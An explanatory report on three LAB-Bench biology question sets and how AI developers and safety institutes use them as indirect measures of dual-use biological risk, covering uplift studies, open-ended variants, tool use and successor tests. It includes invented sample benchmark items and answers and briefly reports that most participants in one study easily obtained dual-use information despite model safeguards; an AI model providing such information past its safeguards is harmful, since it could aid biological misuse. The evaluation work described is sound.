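# ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios: biology benchmarks as measures of dual-use risk in language models

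## What these question sets are and how they came to be used as risk measures

ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios are three sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, published them in July 2024 as part of a larger suite, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), to measure how useful AI systems are to biologists. Within months, government institutes and AI developers were also using the questions as indirect evidence on whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

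Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text in reply to a request. ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to different models to compare them. Much biological skill is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research but could also serve harm, so biology benchmarks tend to measure both useful and potentially harmful abilities. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test new models, wrote in a joint report that a model that aids work with pathogens could contribute to both life-saving treatments and malicious activity (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

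Safety teams are most concerned about uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines it as enabling people "to perform better than with internet-only resources". Suppose 100 beginners try to grow a harmless bacterial culture using only web search, and 30 succeed. If 45 of another 100 succeed when they also have a language model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If 90 in each group succeed, there is no uplift, however good the model's advice.

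A DNA sequence is the order of the four chemical letters A, C, G and T along a DNA molecule. A protocol is a set of written, step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. Molecular cloning means joining pieces of DNA and copying the result in cells, often with a plasmid as the carrier. In the classic teaching example, a jellyfish gene goes into a plasmid and the plasmid goes into a harmless strain of bacteria, which then glow green under ultraviolet light. Someone has to check the gene's sequence, plan how the pieces will join, and follow a protocol to get the plasmid into the cells. The three question sets cover the part of such work that a person can do at a desk.

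### LAB-Bench as a test of usefulness

FutureHouse's stated goal is to automate scientific research, and it built LAB-Bench to track progress towards that. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) introduced 2,457 questions in eight categories and contrasted them with earlier science tests, most of which measure knowledge. FutureHouse wanted to know whether a model could do a researcher's everyday tasks, such as finding a figure in a paper or working out why an experiment failed.

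| Question set | Public questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Find or fix a problem in a laboratory protocol |
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpret and manipulate DNA and protein sequences |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | Reason through a multi-step cloning project |

These counts come from the *LAB-Bench* page of Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests on a UK government site. The other five sets cover searching the scientific literature (LitQA2, 199 questions) and the supplementary files of papers (SuppQA, 82), reading figures (FigQA, 181) and tables (TableQA, 244), and looking things up in biological databases (DbQA, 520). The eight sets contain 1,967 questions, about 80% of the total. FutureHouse held back the remaining fifth to check for contamination, which happens when test questions appear in a model's training text, so the model can score well without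 the skill.

The sets differ greatly in size, which affects how far a score can be relied on. SeqQA supplies 600 of the 741 public questions in the three sets, so a single pooled score would be mostly a SeqQA score. Cloning Scenarios has only 41 questions, 33 of them public, so one answer changes the score on the public set by about three percentage points.

All the questions are multiple-choice, so a simple program can grade them. Rodriques explained that, for most of the categories, FutureHouse did not yet consider models reliable enough to grade answers automatically. Some of the same researchers later introduced a successor suite of more than 1,900 tasks in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists the multiple-choice format among several concessions to ease of grading and to the limits of 2024 models. Another was to paste DNA sequences into the question, where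 a working biologist would open a file or search a database.

Rodriques thought an AI system would have to match humans across the whole suite to be valuable as a scientific assistant, though matching them would not be sufficient. He expected each Cloning Scenarios question to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and he thought high accuracy on that set was probably sufficient for a system to add value, and perhaps also necessary. That is a bold claim to base on 41 questions, but it is about helping biologists, and researchers still use the sets to measure usefulness. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which presents a method for turning biology papers into training data for models, reports results on exactly these three sets to gauge how useful the resulting model could be in designing protocols, so a higher score there is a good result.

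### Why safety teams took it up

A test of whether a model can help biologists also appears to measure whether it can help anyone else doing biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, classifies troubleshooting laboratory protocols under biological risk because the skill could lower technical barriers for people attempting to build biological weapons. US AISI had reasoned similarly in 2024, when it ran five of the eight LAB-Bench sets on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that October. It singled out ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios as the sets that "may be particularly relevant for assessing potential biological risks" because they cover core tasks in laboratory work with biological agents.

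By then the questions were already becoming a standard part of AI safety evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, included LAB-Bench in its list of public safety evaluations for biology. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results for ProtocolQA, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for LAB-Bench. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines both evaluations as tests of chemical and biological capability. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted parts of LAB-Bench among the three public benchmarks that developers used most often to assess biological risk. They also noted that LAB-Bench "was not designed to measure risky dual-use biology capabilities".

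Tests about hazardous biology are more relevant to risk, so much of the appeal of these question sets was practical. In 2024 models already performed at or near expert level on many tests of textbook knowledge, and US AISI argued that small further gains on those tests revealed little about capability or risk. On LAB-Bench, models were still well below human level almost everywhere, so scores had room to rise and a rise would be informative. FutureHouse had also collected answers from PhD-level biologists, so testers already had a human baseline for comparison. Models have since closed much of the gap. Laurent and colleagues cite several cases of near-saturation or superhuman performance on LAB-Bench sets. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a 2026 study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues for the research institute RAND, found that many tasks across dual-use biology benchmarks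 no longer yield information about what newer models can do.

Ease of use mattered as well. With the Inspect Evals software, anyone who has access to a model can run each question set with one command, and the software marks the answers. A trial with people takes far more work. To find out whether language models help beginners with lab work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 participants and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They finished the trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. A developer with a release date to meet can run a benchmark in the meantime and run it again on the next model. This repeatability is the clearest advantage of benchmarks, which Ho and Berg call the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison across developers and over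 time.

Because the questions cover ordinary, harmless laboratory work, FutureHouse could publish most of them, and outsiders can inspect what a score is based on. Ho and Berg found that developers described most of their non-public biological-risk tests in too little detail for others to interpret, and they doubted that caution about spreading dangerous information fully explained this. Models are also less likely to refuse harmless questions, so a question about routine cloning comes closer to measuring ability alone. On a hazardous task, a refusal can get the same score as a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored every refusal as zero in one group of virology tasks.

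These question sets are convenient, but they measure what safety teams want to know only indirectly. US AISI acknowledged this, writing that its biology tests covered practical research tasks and left out knowledge of biological weapons and other plainly risky activities.

### The chain from score to risk

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduced a long review devoted mostly to how far measurements of this kind sit from an estimate of real-world risk. For LAB-Bench, the reasoning that covers the distance has four links:

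1. Score: the model answers a large share of the questions correctly.
2. General laboratory competence: the model reasons well about ordinary laboratory work, including problems unlike the ones in the test.
3. Help on a harmful project: a person with bad intentions can get correct and usable advice from the model.
4. Success: with that advice, the person completes something at which they would otherwise have failed.

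Running the benchmark establishes only the score. Competence, help and success can each fail to follow, so each needs its own evidence, and confidence should fall with each step. If someone gives each of the three steps after the score an 80% probability, assuming the previous one holds, they should give the conclusion only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if the score is undisputed. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any chain of steps like this.

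Benchmark designers can most directly test the step from score to competence. Rodriques warned at the outset that a model can beat chance by ruling out unlikely options and guessing among the rest, and he saw signs of this in Cloning Scenarios. The successor suite provides another check because it tests similar skills with fewer aids, such as multiple-choice options. Laurent and colleagues found that accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the newer suite, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of that drop must come from harder material, so it doesn't show exactly how much the old scores overstated the models' competence. It does suggest that a high score on the 2024 questions overstates how well the same model would handle a realistic version of the work. Scores can also understate competence. US AISI found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on SeqQA once it could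 run DNA-analysis software, which a real user might well have.

Competence in ordinary biology then has to carry over to a harmful project, part of which lies outside ordinary biology. The Frontier Model Forum treats general scientific reasoning and hazardous biological knowledge as separate domains of testing, and it divides the hazardous domain into stages, from the first idea to the effects of an attack. LAB-Bench has no questions about most of those stages. The advice also has to reach the person in usable form. A developer's safeguards may block it, although about 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The person also has to ask well. In the same study, which included LAB-Bench among its eight task sets, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A model that does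 well on an exam can still advise badly in conversation. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the transcripts of the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the models had often given participants incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They also found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models, so the weakness may be temporary.

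Only a comparison between people working with and without a model can establish whether it helps them succeed. The results so far differ greatly between computer and laboratory work. In a study of computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial in which one group used the leading models of mid-2025, chosen partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. In that group, 5.2% completed the core laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of the group with only the internet. Only nine people finished in all, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Still, models with strong benchmark scores produced no measurable uplift on the trial's main outcome, and no benchmark result could have revealed this.

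Even a trial like that leaves some of the last link to judgement. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, whereas a malicious actor would have to obtain all of that, preferably without being noticed. But Ho and Berg point out that such an actor could keep trying for much longer than a study lasts, and with more determination than a volunteer.

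## ProtocolQA: finding the error in a laboratory protocol

Of the three question sets, ProtocolQA comes closest to testing the help a struggling beginner would want from a language model, which is an explanation of why an experiment failed and what to do differently next time. The way FutureHouse wrote the questions affects how well the scores indicate that a model could coach someone through wet-lab work, meaning hands-on work with biological materials and liquids. Whether the solver sees a list of possible answers also has a surprisingly large effect on this.

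### From a published protocol to a question

Each question begins with a published protocol. The question writer alters or omits a step, describes the failed result that would follow, and offers several possible fixes, one of which is correct. Meta tested the open-weight model CWM on ProtocolQA. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the task as reasoning from the hypothetical outcome back to the step that needs changing or adding. The questions can be solved without special software. Rodriques attributed several of the first models' low LAB-Bench scores to missing tools, but not their ProtocolQA scores.

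An invented example shows the form. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a routine way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA. A machine heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers can stick to the ends of the chosen stretch. It then warms the tube again, and an enzyme builds new strands starting from the primers. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Suppose the solver reads this protocol:

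1. Mix the sample DNA, two primers, DNA building blocks, buffer and a heat-stable copying enzyme in a tube.
2. Heat the tube to 95 °C for two minutes.
3. Run 30 cycles of 72 °C for 30 seconds, 58 °C for 30 seconds and 72 °C for one minute.
4. Run the product on a gel, which sorts DNA by length and shows it as bands.

The gel shows no band. Which change would fix the problem?

- A. Raise the first temperature in each cycle to 95 °C.
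- B. Lower the second temperature in each cycle to 54 °C.
- C. Lengthen the last part of each cycle to two minutes.
- D. Double the amount of sample DNA.

The answer is A. The strands separate during the two minutes at 95 °C, so the enzyme can copy them once, but 72 °C is too cool to separate them again, so the copying stops. The other three options are plausible wrong answers because they are sensible things to try when a PCR fails. If the writer had instead deleted the enzyme from the first step, the correct fix would have been to add it.

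A solver can get this right by understanding what each temperature does and working out what happens when it changes, or by remembering that PCR cycles nearly always start at about 95 °C and noticing that this one doesn't. Both methods earn the same mark, but only the first would help with an unfamiliar procedure.

### Taking away the answer options

OpenAI (2024) rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require a short written answer instead of a choice among four options, since a scientist whose experiment has failed has no such list. It tested its o1 model on these questions and published the results in o1's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. In the PCR example, the solver would see the protocol and the empty gel, and would have to write that the first temperature in each cycle is too low. OpenAI considered this version harder and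 more realistic. For comparison, it gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience.

| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | about 79% | 42% (median), 57% (consensus) |
| o1-preview | 81% | below 42% |
| o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o | 24 points | 8 points |

The 79% comes from FutureHouse's experts, who could search the internet. The 81% is OpenAI's figure for the final version of o1-preview, the forerunner of o1. OpenAI cited this multiple-choice test when it rated that model's risk. The consensus figure pools the answers of the 19 scientists, while the median is the middle scientist's score. The two groups of experts were different people, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

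When given answer options, o1-preview did as well as experts who had internet access, but without the options, it and every other model OpenAI tested scored below the median scientist. Refusals can't explain the low scores, because a version of o1 without safety training did about as well as the finished one.

Without the answer options, the experts' score fell by about 37 points and o1-preview's by at least 39. The options seem to have helped people about as much as they helped the model, so the model's drop does not by itself show that it had been exploiting them by elimination and guessing, the problem Rodriques had warned about.

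Some simple arithmetic suggests that guessing is only part of it. Suppose a solver can find the error unaided in a share *k* of the questions, and on the others guesses among *m* options that still look plausible. The expected multiple-choice score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

If *k* is 0.42, the median expert's open-ended score, blind guessing among five options would raise the score to about 54%. A solver who could always narrow the options to two would reach 71%. To reach 79%, *m* would have to be about 1.6, so the solver would often have to eliminate every wrong answer rather than guess.

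Much of the difference probably comes from recognition. A biologist who would never have suspected the first temperature may see option A and realise at once that it must be right. The options also show what kind of explanation the question writer had in mind. Without them, a competent scientist faced with an empty gel might suggest ordering fresh primers, a reasonable first step that a grader would mark wrong. Unlike the multiple-choice score, the open-ended score therefore depends on whether the solver can think of the error unaided and whether the solver's best guess happens to match the answer key.

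The last row of the table shows a large improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview on the multiple-choice questions but only a modest one on the open-ended questions. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, which helps when checking a handful of options against a protocol one by one. It is plausible that this explains a good part of the 24-point gain, and that a user who could only describe a failed experiment would see less of the improvement.

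Later results have widened the contrast between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that multiple-choice ProtocolQA scores more than doubled over the models it covers. It also lists three biology tests on which the top models beat the experts without tools. ProtocolQA is not one of them, so o1-preview's two-point lead is best read as a tie. Open-ended scores have moved much less. The best of three new models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) scored 43.5%, while OpenAI had reported 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex earlier that year. By July OpenAI was comparing models with the 80th percentile of the same 19 scientists, 54%, and every model was still below it.

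A plateau at 44% is odd for models that had improved so much elsewhere. The models may lack the skill, but a less reassuring explanation is that the answer key is flawed. OpenAI describes the planted errors as "egregious", yet the pooled answers of 19 scientists matched the key only 57% of the time. Either the errors are harder to find than "egregious" implies, or a fair number of answers that would have worked are marked wrong. If the key is at fault, the highest achievable score is well below 100%, and a model could stay under the experts' threshold while getting better at the real task. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require checking whether the fixes proposed in the rejected answers were really wrong.

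The open-ended version is nevertheless now a regular part of safety reporting. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes it alongside the multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* report also include it, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 equals or beats GPT-5.5 on all of those tests except a set of virology questions.

### BioLP-Bench and the problem of agreement between tests

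If ProtocolQA measures a general ability to troubleshoot, another test of error-finding should rank models in roughly the same way. The obvious test to compare is BioLP-Bench, which Ivanov released in 2024. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* explains that it covers 11 laboratory techniques, including PCR and DNA sequencing, and that the solver has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring changes that make no difference. In a PCR protocol, a harmless change might be three minutes of initial heating instead of two. Solvers write their answers, and a language model grades them.

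Two models from 2024, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, got close scores on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, with 48% and 53% respectively. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 17%, more than twice Claude's 7%.

BioLP-Bench may be harder than ProtocolQA. Its human experts averaged 38.4%, about half of what FutureHouse's experts scored on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI found that o1-preview scored 36%, also about half of its ProtocolQA score. Relative to the experts, o1-preview performed about the same on both tests. The expert scores may not be comparable, since the BioLP-Bench experts were graduate students and FutureHouse's were PhD-level scientists, but one would expect this pattern if the tests measured the same skill at different levels of difficulty.

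This reply works for o1-preview but less well for the other two models. Halving their ProtocolQA scores gives 24% for Claude and about 27% for GPT-4o, and both scored far below that. Harder tests tend to lower weaker solvers' scores more, so an exact halving shouldn't be expected. Allowing for lucky guesses doesn't help much either. With five options per question and blind guessing whenever the solver doesn't know, scores of 48% and 53% correspond to knowing about 35% and 41% of the answers, which are still close together.

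Chance better explains part of the gap. Five percentage points on ProtocolQA is only five or six questions, too few to show which model is better or by how much. BioLP-Bench gives steadier results, and Meta reports margins of error of two to three points for models scoring between 12.5% and 25%. GPT-4o may well have been the better troubleshooter all along, by a margin that ProtocolQA, the smaller test, could not detect. The harmless changes may explain some of the rest, since a model that flags anything unusual in a protocol could do reasonably well on ProtocolQA, where the answer options limit what it can flag, and badly on BioLP-Bench.

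ProtocolQA still has some value as a measure of troubleshooting, but these limitations mean that a difference of a few points between two models should be given almost no weight. They also mean that a developer who reports one error-finding test should report another beside it. Meta reported both ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench for CWM and three other open-weight models. All four scored below the experts on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, and the highest score among them on BioLP-Bench was 25%, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

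### Planted errors and public protocols

Ho and Berg object to how FutureHouse made the questions. The errors are artificial, and it is unclear how well they reflect those made in real laboratories. Also, a person who wanted to carry out a published procedure could look up the correct version, and would not need a model to find the error in a corrupted copy.

People make mistakes even with a correct protocol. The point about public protocols is right if taken literally, since hardly anyone works from a sabotaged one, but a student with a perfect PCR protocol can still set the machine to 72 °C instead of 95 °C and get the same empty gel. To find the mistake, someone has to reason from the missing band to the separation of the strands, as in the test question. ProtocolQA leaves out the stage before that, because its mistakes are written in the protocol. A student in the laboratory believes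 that every step went as written, so a useful adviser has to ask the right questions to find out that one did not.

A second difficulty is that the protocols are public, which affects the models more than the people. A model has probably been trained on many of the original protocols, or on very similar ones, so it could spot a number that looks wrong without knowing why it matters. FutureHouse's unpublished questions can show whether a model has memorised the test, but not whether it has memorised the protocols the test was based on.

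Planting errors has a large advantage because the question writer knows the answer. Real failures seldom come with a confirmed cause. An experiment may fail for two reasons at once, or work on the second attempt for no identifiable reason, and such cases make poor exam questions. However, planted errors tend to be simpler and more obvious than real ones.

ProtocolQA can be too easy and still work as a rule-out test. Such a test is easier than the feared real task, so clear failure is evidence that the model can't help with that task. A model that can't find a glaring error in a common protocol is unlikely to find a subtle one in a rare protocol. Ho and Berg accept this reasoning. They regard poor results on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good results as highly ambiguous. But the argument requires clear failure, and by the end of 2024 models no longer clearly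 failed the multiple-choice version. A model that gives the expected fix on 43.5% of the open-ended questions hasn't clearly failed either, and the median scientist in OpenAI's group did no better.

### Protocols from scientists' own notebooks

OpenAI tried to avoid public protocols in its next test, TroubleshootingBench. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as genetics and microbiology to write down procedures they had used themselves. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduced an error in how someone carried out the protocol, such as poor technique in breaking up a sample, and described the resulting failure. After independent review, OpenAI had 52 protocols and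 156 questions.

The questions were meant to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. An error of technique is closer to the student's slip at the PCR machine than a misprint in a protocol is. But the error still has to be described in writing, and a skill that can be tested in writing is only partly tacit. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other PhD scientists, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In August 2025 every model scored below that, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

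By July 2026 the best of the GPT-5.6 models had reached 48.0%, well above the threshold. The same model scored below the experts' threshold on famous published procedures but above it on private ones that it could not have read. One would expect the opposite if models relied on remembered protocols.

Most of this reversal comes from the experts' scores. The model scored 43.5% and 48.0% on the two tests, while the expert thresholds were further apart, at 54% and 36.4%. Scientists apparently found the private protocols much harder than the well-known ones, perhaps because each protocol came from one person's specialty and the 12 scientists who took the test worked in other specialties. A model has no specialty, so a change of subject affects it less. Whether it has passed "expert level" in troubleshooting therefore depends largely on which experts took which test.

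OpenAI also noted that GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and suggested that the test might be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to be useful in comparing them. Saturation at about 48% would be strange unless roughly half the questions had answers that no solver could be expected to match. OpenAI also mentioned noise, which is enough to explain a small drop on a test of 156 questions.

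### Longer protocols and real modifications

FutureHouse's own successor to ProtocolQA is ProtocolQA2, the troubleshooting part of LABBench2. Each of its 125 tasks still has a planted error and a bad result. Laurent and colleagues hired domain experts to write the questions and told them to choose errors that would cause an unambiguous failure, such as a wrong incubation temperature. This reduces one weakness of open-ended questions, which is that a bad result may have several reasonable explanations. The protocols are longer and more complex than before, and in some tasks the solver has to find the error inside a document such as a PDF. Most of the protocols come from public collections, but the experts could also submit their own, some of them unpublished.

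Laurent and colleagues added an instruction that each answer should name only one important error. Without it, models tend to suggest several changes, and a grader would have to decide whether to give credit for a list of ten possible errors that includes the right one. Such a list might help a researcher who could test each suggestion quickly and easily, but it would be nearly useless if each test took a week. A score under the one-error rule measures how often the model's best guess is correct, which is a stricter standard than most users would apply.

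All of these tests rely on invented errors. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses changes that scientists had made to real protocols. The team works at Benchling, which makes laboratory software for biologists, and compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted in that software for their own experiments. They built 149 tasks from the differences, based on 96 protocols. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task, and only highly rated tasks went into the set, which appeared in August 2026.

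The model receives the correct published protocol, a question phrased as a scientist might ask it, and access to the internet. This bears directly on Ho and Berg's objection, because the solver already has the right protocol and has to work out how to use it. For example, a scientist who wants to copy a much longer piece of DNA by PCR has to change the standard protocol. The copying step has to be longer, the usual enzyme may not be able to copy the whole piece, and the gel needs a different set of size markers.

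Grading uses a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover. Each point earns 0, 1 or 2, and the score is the weighted sum divided by the maximum possible. If the three points in the PCR example have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that fully covers the copying step, partly covers the enzyme and omits the markers gets (5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 20, or 65%. Because these scores include partial credit, they are not directly comparable with ProtocolQA's, which count each answer as right or wrong.

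Claude Opus 5 came first of nine models with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Sivakumar and colleagues did not have human experts take the test, so it is unclear how impressive that score is. They also chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on everyday adjustments. The scores also depend on the grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, which was one of the nine models tested. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it gave every model a higher score and raised its own the most, by 10.6 points against an average of 5.7. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score under both graders, so its first place is probably secure, but its exact percentage is less certain.

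Only 29 of the 149 tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. Many of the rest involve checking an experimental plan or interpreting a measurement, so the overall score is a weaker measure of error-finding than the test's name might suggest. Models did comparatively well when reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, and worse when judging which explanation or approach an expert would consider most likely. Sivakumar and colleagues think this may be why troubleshooting was one of the weaker areas. It would also fit the pattern in ProtocolQA, where a list of options removes the need for most of that judgement.

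They also ran each task ten times. If someone always picked the best of the ten answers, Claude Opus 5's score would rise from 59.2% to 75.3%. An experienced scientist might be able to choose well among them, but a beginner would mostly have to try them to find out which was best.

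## SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios: working with DNA sequences

Most SeqQA questions have one right answer that ordinary laboratory software can compute in a fraction of a second, whereas judging a suggested fix for a failed experiment takes experience. SeqQA scores therefore depend heavily on whether the model may use software such as a code interpreter or a DNA-analysis program during the test. The same model can score well below human experts or slightly above them depending on that setting. Cloning Scenarios questions cover whole projects, and software has made much less difference to scores on them.

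### Fifteen kinds of sequence question

SeqQA's 600 public questions come in 15 kinds, with 40 questions of each. Within a kind, the task stays the same and the sequences change. The main skills are counting, translating, locating a short sequence inside a long one, and choosing primers. An invented sequence of 20 letters is enough to show all four:

ATGGCATTCGAACTGGATTA

A typical counting question is what share of the letters are G or C. This sequence has five Gs and three Cs, so the share is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Biologists care about this share because G and C hold the two strands of DNA together more tightly than A and T do, which affects the temperature at which the strands separate in a PCR machine.

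Translating means working out which protein a gene encodes. Each group of three letters specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Here the groups are ATG, GCA, TTC, GAA, CTG and GAT, with two letters left over. The fourth group, GAA, specifies glutamate. A solver who starts one letter late reads TGG, CAT, TCG, AAC, TGG and ATT, and gets all six amino acids wrong. SeqQA includes questions about which amino acid a protein has at a given position and how many stretches of a sequence could encode a protein of a certain size.

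Locating questions often involve restriction enzymes, which cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. An enzyme that recognises TTCGAA would bind here at letters 7 to 12. In SeqQA, the sequence is much longer, and the solver has to work out how many pieces the enzyme would leave or how long they would be. Working out the length of a PCR product also involves locating sequences, because the solver has to find where each primer binds.

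Choosing primers is more complicated because one primer matches the sequence as written and the other has to match the opposite strand. To find the second primer, the solver swaps A with T and C with G, then reads the result backwards. The last six letters above, GGATTA, become TAATCC.

These tasks don't need much biological insight, but every letter has to be right, and language models are poorly suited to that. Before a model processes text, software breaks it into chunks called tokens. In English these are often whole words, but a DNA sequence is split into irregular chunks of a few letters each. To count the Gs in a sequence, a model must in effect have learned the spelling of each chunk and keep a running total. A short program can count them exactly by going through the letters one at a time.

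Small error rates also add up over long sequences. If a model handles each letter correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will process 20 letters without a mistake 98% of the time, but 3,000 letters, about the length of a small plasmid, only 5% of the time.

### Predicting what a cloning plan will produce

A question in Cloning Scenarios describes a multi-step project and asks about the outcome, such as the length of the final piece of DNA. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to use scientific software, reports that FutureHouse took the scenarios from real laboratory notebooks.

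A single step might look like this textbook problem. A circular plasmid is 5,000 base pairs long (a base pair is one letter and its partner on the other strand). An enzyme cuts it at positions 1,000 and 2,200. How long are the pieces?

One piece runs from position 1,000 to 2,200, so it is 1,200 base pairs long. The other runs from 2,200 to the end of the numbering at 5,000, then continues around the circle to 1,000, so its length is 2,800 + 1,000 = 3,800 base pairs. A solver who forgets that the plasmid is circular will report three pieces, of 1,000, 1,200 and 2,800 base pairs.

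Each test question has several steps, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. FutureHouse's experts, using DNA software, spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question and got about 60% right. Rodriques warned that this figure might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists, because the questions were so laborious that the experts often didn't think them worth the time. Without tools, a near-final version of o1-preview answered 13 of the 33 public questions correctly (39.4%), about halfway between blind guessing and the experts' score.

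Laurent and colleagues note that models have since outscored the experts on this set, but they repeat the warning about the human score. Because the experts partly gave up, "above expert level" overstates the models' result.

### Giving models the experts' software

FutureHouse let its experts use any tool except AI chatbots, but the first models it tested had no tools. US AISI gave models tools in late 2024, first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1. For SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, each model had a Python interpreter to run code and free packages for handling sequences, designing primers and simulating cloning. US AISI also gave o1 a package that simulates the assembly of DNA pieces.

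The model wrote code, the test software ran it in a sealed-off environment and returned the output, and the model then either wrote more code or submitted an answer. Before the real test, staff did trial runs, read the logs and adjusted the set-up to prevent common errors. This is part of elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance.

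| Model | SeqQA with tools | Cloning Scenarios with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Significant gain, to slightly above the experts | No clear effect, still well below the experts |
| o1 | Significant gain, to just below the experts | Marginal gain, still below the experts |

These findings come from US AISI and UK AISI's joint reports on Claude and o1, which show the scores as charts. Narayanan and colleagues report that Claude scored 87% on SeqQA with tools.

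OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length, but it did no better than Claude on SeqQA, most likely because the early version tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary of the test, describes these problems. The testers worked around them but thought that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests, so o1's result is best read as a minimum.

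Software may have helped much more on SeqQA than on Cloning Scenarios because a SeqQA question turns almost directly into a few lines of code. In a cloning scenario, the solver first has to work out from an English description which pieces of DNA exist after each step, before there is anything to compute. If models were making mistakes at that stage, a Python interpreter wouldn't have helped. The tools may still have helped a little on Cloning Scenarios, but 33 questions are too few to show a small gain.

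US AISI also had o1 attempt each cloning question 20 times with tools and scored its most frequent answer, and o1 then matched the experts. This kind of voting helps when a model's errors are spread across several options. If a model picks the right option on 40% of its attempts and each of four wrong options on 15%, the right one will usually be the most frequent. Voting makes the result worse if the model picks one particular wrong option half the time. The gain suggests that many of o1's mistakes on these questions were slips it didn't make every time. The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, who answered once, but a real user can also ask a model the same question 20 times.

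Software didn't remove every error on SeqQA. In the o1 test, US AISI rewrote five of the 15 kinds of question so that the model, which still had its Python tools, had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Accuracy generally fell, except on questions about how many pieces an enzyme cuts a sequence into, where the answer options had apparently helped little. Many of the wrong answers were off by a single letter. For one PCR product, o1 gave a length of 380 letters, and the answer key had 379. For another sequence, it gave pieces of 50, 876 and 74 letters, and the key had 49, 876 and 75.

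Both sets of pieces add up to 1,000, so o1 had evidently found both cutting sites but placed each cut one letter too late. A likely cause is that biologists number the first letter of a sequence 1, while many programs number it 0. Narayanan and colleagues found that their models had to learn to convert between the two. An ordinary gel would not show a one-letter difference in pieces of this size, but if someone used the same calculation to join two parts of a gene, every amino acid after the join could be wrong. Multiple-choice questions hide the error, because a solver who gets 380 will choose 379 if it is the closest option.

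Narayanan and colleagues then showed that a model needs little general ability to score high on SeqQA. They gave DNA software to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. At first it solved 1% of the questions. They trained it on 2,841 successful solutions, mostly from a larger model, and then on its own successes over eight further rounds. With a majority vote over 945 attempts at each question, it scored 89% on questions that FutureHouse had not published. The 945 attempts cost about 62 cents per question, while FutureHouse had paid its human experts between $4 and $12 per question.

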